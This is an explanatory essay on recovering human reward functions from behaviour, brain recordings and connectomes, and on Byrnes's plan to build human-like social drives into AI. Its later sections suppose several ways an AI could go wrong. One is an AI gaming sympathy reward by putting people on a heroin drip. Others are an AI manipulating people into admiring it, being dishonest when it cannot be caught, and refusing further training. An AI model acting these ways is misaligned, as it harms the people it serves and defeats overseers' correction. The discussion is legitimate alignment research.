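In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes an agent's choices and looks for a reward function that would make them sensible. One set of choices can fit many reward functions. For example, learners that gave different weights to a companion's meal shared equally reliably until sharing required a greater sacrifice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) discusses how combining behaviour from several tasks reduces this ambiguity.

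Another kind of ambiguity survives however many tasks the observer sees. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that an agent's best policy stays the same when its reward r changes to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before a step and s′ the situation after it. Φ, called a potential, can assign any number to each situation. A reward's value is multiplied by the discount γ, a fraction between 0 and 1, for each step of waiting.

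Suppose someone is either alone or with a friend, and at each step can stay put or switch. The original reward is 1 for staying with the friend and 0 otherwise. Let γ be 0.9 and Φ be 10 when alone and 0 when with the friend.

| Step | r | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | r′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, stays alone | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Alone, joins the friend | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| With the friend, stays | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| With the friend, leaves | 0 | +9 | 9 |

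Under r′, the largest reward comes from walking out on the friend, but the best policy is still to stay. Staying forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 under both functions. Leaving for good is worth 0 under both. Under r′, the person who leaves gets 9 at once and then −1 at every later step, which comes to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. In general, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so the additions cancel except for the potential of the starting situation, which is the same for every plan.

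A machine that maximised r′ would act just like one that maximised r, but only if it discounted the future as the person does. With γ = 0.5, a machine that had r would still stay with the friend, but one that had r′ would leave, because leaving for good would now be worth 9 − 0.5 × 2 = 8 and staying only 2. A reward function recovered from one learner can therefore produce the wrong behaviour in another, even if it explains everything the first one did.

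Watching someone learn may not reveal whether they have such a reward either. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with the extra reward makes the same updates as one without it whose initial estimates are adjusted using Φ. For many ways of choosing actions, the two behave identically throughout. An observer who saw a baby drawn to faces might be unable to tell whether the baby had inherited a reward of this kind or an estimate that faces are worth approaching.

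So far we have assumed that the agent makes the best choices available to it, but people often don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person as a reward function plus a "planner", the process that turns wants into actions, with all its biases. An observer sees only the resulting actions. If a child shares a toy, perhaps she likes to see her friend happy and chooses sensibly. But she would also share it if she hated to see her friend happy and always chose the worst option by her own standards, or if her planner ignored rewards and just produced whatever she does. All three explanations would fit everything she ever does, so observing her for longer could not distinguish them.

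Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual scientific preference for the simplest account doesn't help identify the true one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The account without any real wants is among the shortest, because it contains little more than a description of the behaviour. The account with the opposite wants is about as long as the true one, since it only reverses two signs. Their argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could always contrive a language in which the true account was shortest.

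Human motives can still be inferred despite this result, but an observer has to add an assumption that behaviour can't supply, such as that people usually have some success in getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people must share assumptions like this, since they often agree about who is being irrational. The proof applies only to observers who have nothing but behaviour to go on. A neuroscientist who could study the planner directly might rule out the possibility that the brain always picks the worst option.

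Even a perfect account of an adult's wants would not identify the innate drives behind them. An adult who cares about fair trials learned to do so, and many different drives could have started that learning. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) notes that people care about far more than they can show in their actions, and proposes inferring some of a person's values from their other values. That could help a machine guess what the person would want in a new situation, but it wouldn't reveal which rewards produced those values.

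Recordings of brain activity offer a more direct approach. If some dopamine neurons report a prediction error δ, and V is the brain's estimate of future reward, the learning rule from the example of the child and the toy can be rearranged:

r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests recovering rewards in roughly this way. But a researcher has to estimate V, and any error that varies with the situation enters the inferred reward as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the same term that couldn't be identified from behaviour. Dopamine neurons also differ from one another, and their signals change with hunger, thirst and age, so the researcher would be estimating something that keeps changing.

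Another method is to train artificial networks on different objectives and see which network's activity most resembles the brain's. This has not distinguished well between objectives. In one comparison, a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting how listeners' brains responded to English podcasts. The listeners knew only English, so their brains were certainly not learning to translate German.

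### Reading the circuits in brain tissue

Anatomy can provide some of the information that behaviour does not. An anatomist would want a connectome (a map of the connections between neurons) and a list of the cell types and the chemicals they use. Experiments would then have to show what each group of cells does.

Li, Butler and colleagues (2026) combined several of these in a small part of the mouse hypothalamus, the paraventricular nucleus. They mapped its cell types and worked out which ones send signals to the spinal cord and which to the parabrachial nuclei in the brainstem. When they silenced one type, identified by the gene *Brs3*, the mice gained weight. These cells reduce eating through their connection to the parabrachial nuclei. The study recovered one part of the circuitry for feeling full, but the mouse hypothalamus and nearby amygdala have some 1,400 clusters of neurons, so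 recovering the rest of their circuits this way would take much more work.

Wiring may also be a poorer guide to these areas than to the cortex. Neuroscience News' *A Unique Neural Microcircuit in the Ventromedial Hypothalamus* reports that adult mice have few chemical synapses within the ventromedial hypothalamus, the area involved in fighting and mating. A connectome records synapses, so it would miss much of what happens there if the cells influence each other mainly by releasing substances that drift through the tissue.

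Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. In September 2026, a team led by the Janelia Research Campus published one for the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Researchers can compare it with maps of female flies to study courtship and aggression, which may help them find innate social circuits. A checked map of a whole larval zebrafish brain is forthcoming. Januszewski and Jain's group is helping to map only part of the mouse brain, and they say that modelling all 86 billion neurons of the human brain is not yet feasible.

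The best-known wiring map of a mammalian brain covers a cubic millimetre of mouse tissue, mainly visual cortex. It contains more than half a billion connections, and researchers had recorded the neurons' activity while the mouse watched video clips, so they could match wiring to function (Princeton University, 2025). A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*.

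Most of the cost of mapping a mouse brain comes from checking the computer's tracing of each neuron. In 2023, a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging the brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading $7–21 billion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, now thinks a mouse connectome could be completed in about five years for $100 million. This would save money by swelling the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve it, labelling each neuron with its own colour, and using AI for more of the tracing. Nobody has yet combined these methods on a whole mouse brain.

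Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron and recent zebrafish projects about $100. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a fall towards $1 by 2030. Multiplying these figures by the number of neurons gives a rough idea of what a whole brain would cost:

| Brain | Neurons | At $100 per neuron | At $1 per neuron |
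|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | $17 million | $166,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | $7 billion | $70 million |
| Human | 86 billion | $8.6 trillion | $86 billion |

The figures for mammals are probably too low, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish larva.

Someone who wanted only the reward circuits could start with the deep brain areas and leave most of the cortex for later. Even the human hypothalamus, at about 4 cubic centimetres, has roughly eight times the volume of a whole mouse brain. Mapping only the deep areas would also cut through the long fibres that carry their signals elsewhere. The Allen Institute's *Out of the Blue* describes the longest brain cell yet measured in a mouse, which scientists found while studying the locus coeruleus, a tiny nucleus in the brainstem.

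In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes says that a detailed model of human emotions might be possible with a complete human connectome and "a ton of interpretative labor". AI systems could probably do much of that labour, but they couldn't make up for missing experiments. The experiments that showed what the parenting and fighting circuits do in mice would be unethical in people.

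### What a brain emulation would preserve

A whole brain emulation avoids the need to interpret the circuits. If it reproduced the hypothalamus and brainstem accurately, circuits for sympathy and for spite would both keep working, whether or not anyone knew where they were.

For Zanichelli and colleagues, an emulation has to produce the same outputs as the original through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation only has to produce the same outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up.

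By this standard, today's brain models are at an early stage. Schons describes a 2024 model of the fly brain that used the real wiring of 140,000 neurons and reproduced how the fly responds to sugar, but with most of the brain silenced. Another model that year included 86 billion neurons and ran on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of normal speed. Its designers had to guess the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells. Schons expects a human emulation within a few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate.

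Schons thinks that an emulation must include hormones and similar signals, some cells other than neurons, and the changes that experience makes to the wiring. No existing model has all of these. The gap is especially serious for reward because the deep areas influence the rest of the brain largely through chemicals such as dopamine and oxytocin, and electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but little about which chemicals it uses. An emulation could therefore have every connection in the right place and still get the rewards wrong.

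How much of the body and brain an emulation needs is an open question. Suppose a company copied only an adult's cortex, reasoning that it holds most of the person's knowledge. The copy would lack the brainstem circuits that keep the cortex awake. It would also lack the striatum and amygdala, which hold much of what the person had learned about which plans are worth pursuing and which things to fear. On Byrnes's account, the cortex might still represent a friend's distress, but nothing would turn this into a feeling or a reason to act.

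Suppose the company added the striatum and amygdala and found some way to keep the system awake, but still left out the hypothalamus and the brainstem's sources of reward. The copy would regain its old evaluations and might seem like the original person for a while. If learning continued without reward, the simple update rule with a learning rate of 0.1 would reduce a stored value of 1 to 0.35 after ten updates and 0.12 after twenty. Switching off learning would preserve the evaluations, as it did for learner B, but the copy would be like someone who can't form new memories.

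The company might instead supply its own reward, such as 1 for each completed task. If completing tasks started with a value of 0 and a friend's welfare with a value of 1, and the copy updated both equally often, completing tasks would become the more valued of the two at the seventh update. The person's colleagues might not notice anything wrong at first, because the copy would know everything the original knew about friendship.

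This may be too pessimistic. The conditioning studies Carruthers discusses suggest that old valuations can lie dormant instead of disappearing. A shard theorist could add that a copy who cared about its friends might foresee the change and refuse further training, like the woman who never tries heroin, but the copy would have to be able to refuse. It could also remain curious long after it stopped caring about anyone, if the cortex generates some rewards by itself, as it may for curiosity.

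Even an emulation of the whole brain would need realistic signals from a body. The hypothalamus monitors blood sugar, temperature and hormones, so a simulated one that received a blood-sugar reading of zero would respond as if the person were starving. *Distributed control circuits across a brain and cord connectome* (2026) found that in flies, the neurons that control muscles, glands and internal organs are driven mainly by sensors in the same part of the body. Social drives may depend on the body too. Mice can't satisfy their need for company without touch, and if people are similar, an emulation without a sense of touch could feel lonely even when it has company.

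Byrnes thinks brain emulation is a poor emergency plan. If AI that learns like a brain arrived before good brain scans, people would have to invent the scanning technology within a year or two. They would need more time to get the emulations to run without harmful long-term changes in personality. An emulation that was far more powerful than everyone else might also behave worse than the person it came from, even if the copy were perfect.

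### Installing human drives in an artificial learner

An engineer who understood the circuits could choose among them. In the 2026 notes, Byrnes imagines an AI that learns like the human cortex and asks what reward function to put in its code. He would start with sympathy reward and approval reward and leave out the two rewards that come from treating someone as an enemy.

In the simplified formula for the compassion / spite circuit, this means keeping the friend-or-enemy setting positive. In the earlier example, a setting of −0.6 made an enemy's pain bring a reward of +0.24. If the setting could never fall below 0.1, the same pain would bring 0.8 × 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.04, a slight punishment. Byrnes thinks the AI could stand up to bullies without spite, because sympathy for their victims and some planning would be enough.

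An AI built without spite might fail to recognise it in others, because on Byrnes's theory people read others' feelings using concepts they formed from their own. He considers giving the AI a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, or finding some other way to teach it what spite is.

The drives would also be hard to connect to a machine. Most reward functions in artificial intelligence depend only on what the learner does, but *Reward Function Design* points out that human social drives also respond to what the learner thinks. A circuit copied from a person would have no connection to the machine's thoughts. Byrnes suggests either giving the AI human-like emotions, so that it can form concepts of emotion as people do, or letting it watch many hours of video and then searching its network for such concepts, which programmers can label. He leans towards the second option.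 Engineers would not have to copy all of human emotional life, but any errors in the labels would carry over into the rewards.

The AI would also live very differently from a child. Byrnes warns that human drives have always operated in a human body, at human speed and in a human society. Speed alone could change what an AI learned. Suppose a person takes one mental step per second and discounts reward by a factor of 0.9 per step. If a friend smiles one second after a joke, the joke gets credit for 90% of the smile's reward. An AI that thought 100 times faster, with the same discount per step, would take 100 steps before the smile, and the joke would get credit for only 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the reward, or about 0.003%. An engineer could correct the discount, but changing the discount is what made r and r′ lead to different behaviour.

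Without a body, the AI would have fewer chances to learn who its friends are, since nobody could feed it or keep it warm. Developers could choose its friends for it, using software that recognises particular faces. Byrnes notes that they would have more control over whom the AI admires than parents have over whom their teenagers admire. Developers would also have to decide what counts as a person. If the AI's detectors were too narrow, it might be indifferent to some people, and if they were too broad, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

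A capable learner might collect the rewards in ways nobody wanted. Sympathy reward depends on how happy someone seems. If arousal is 0.8 and the friend-or-enemy setting is 0.9, a moderately contented friend with a pleasure of 0.3 brings a reward of 0.22, while a friend on a permanent heroin drip, with a pleasure of 1, brings 0.72. Byrnes expects an AI with sympathy reward alone to choose the drip, or something like it.

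Byrnes hopes that approval reward would prevent this, as he thinks it usually does in people. But a sufficiently powerful AI could arrange for people to admire it whatever it did. He suggests that people may be honest largely because they can imagine getting caught, in which case an AI that knew it couldn't be caught would have no reason to be honest. But he also notes that some people try to live up to a fictional character or a religious figure, whose opinion they can't manipulate. He concludes that this kind of pride could survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the AI's designers set it up in the right way. Few people have had that much power over everyone else, so human experience provides little evidence on the question.

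Byrnes puts more hope in pride that grows out of the learner's own enthusiasms. Someone who loves wine tends to admire other people who love it, and then to take pride in being a wine expert. Similarly, an AI with an innate dislike of confusion might take pride in finding things out and explaining them honestly. If it instead started out wanting one person's approval, it would probably first learn to seem honest, because that person reacts to how honest it seems. Byrnes bases this largely on his own temperament. He expects the plan to fail, but he likes the alternatives even less.

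The designers would also have to decide whether to let the drives keep updating the AI's values. If they did, a sufficiently inventive AI would eventually find situations in which the reward did not match the designers' intentions. If they stopped the updates, the AI's understanding of the world would still change, and its old evaluations might no longer fit. For example, an AI whose updates stopped before it encountered a brain emulation might have no settled intuition about whether the emulation was a person. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* adds that stopping makes the result depend on the path the AI took. Byrnes tentatively prefers to let the updates continue, as they do in people, and to rely on the AI to protect the values it cares about.

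### Butlin's doubts about human reward as a target

A machine could also use the human reward function without having such a function itself, by trying to give people whatever that function rewards. The philosopher Patrick Butlin assesses this proposal in *AI alignment and human reward* (2021). He starts by noting that people value things in several ways, including through desires, preferences and rewards, so anyone who wants an AI to promote human values has to say which kind they mean.

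Butlin's test is whether a life that scored highly would be good for the person living it. A high-reward life would arguably pass. It would include plenty of food and little injury or illness, and if social rewards require real relationships, it would include friends and family. Progress in learning also seems to be rewarding, so such a life would probably include knowledge and skill. Innate rewards are also, in one sense, people's most basic values, since their other values develop from them and depend on circumstances.

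Butlin then gives reasons for doubt. If the source of reward lies inside the organism, as Barto and others argue, then the agent that receives it is only part of the person. On that view, a machine could give someone a high-reward life by stimulating their brain. The relation between reward and pleasure is also uncertain. If they are the same, a life of pleasant illusions would be very high in reward, and many philosophers think such a life would not be good.

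These objections apply only indirectly to giving an AI human-like drives, because its designers want it to behave well and need not care whether its own life is rewarding. They matter because of sympathy reward, which leads the AI to try to make people seem happy. The heroin drip is a crude version of Butlin's pleasant illusion, and the drive can't rule out such outcomes unless it responds to something besides apparent pleasure.

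Butlin's most basic doubt is whether people have a reward function at all. Many researchers think the brain contains several systems for learning values, and these could use different reward functions. Reinforcement learning may also be the wrong model of how people choose. If there are several functions, an engineer could try to install all of them, but would also have to copy how the brain settles conflicts between them.
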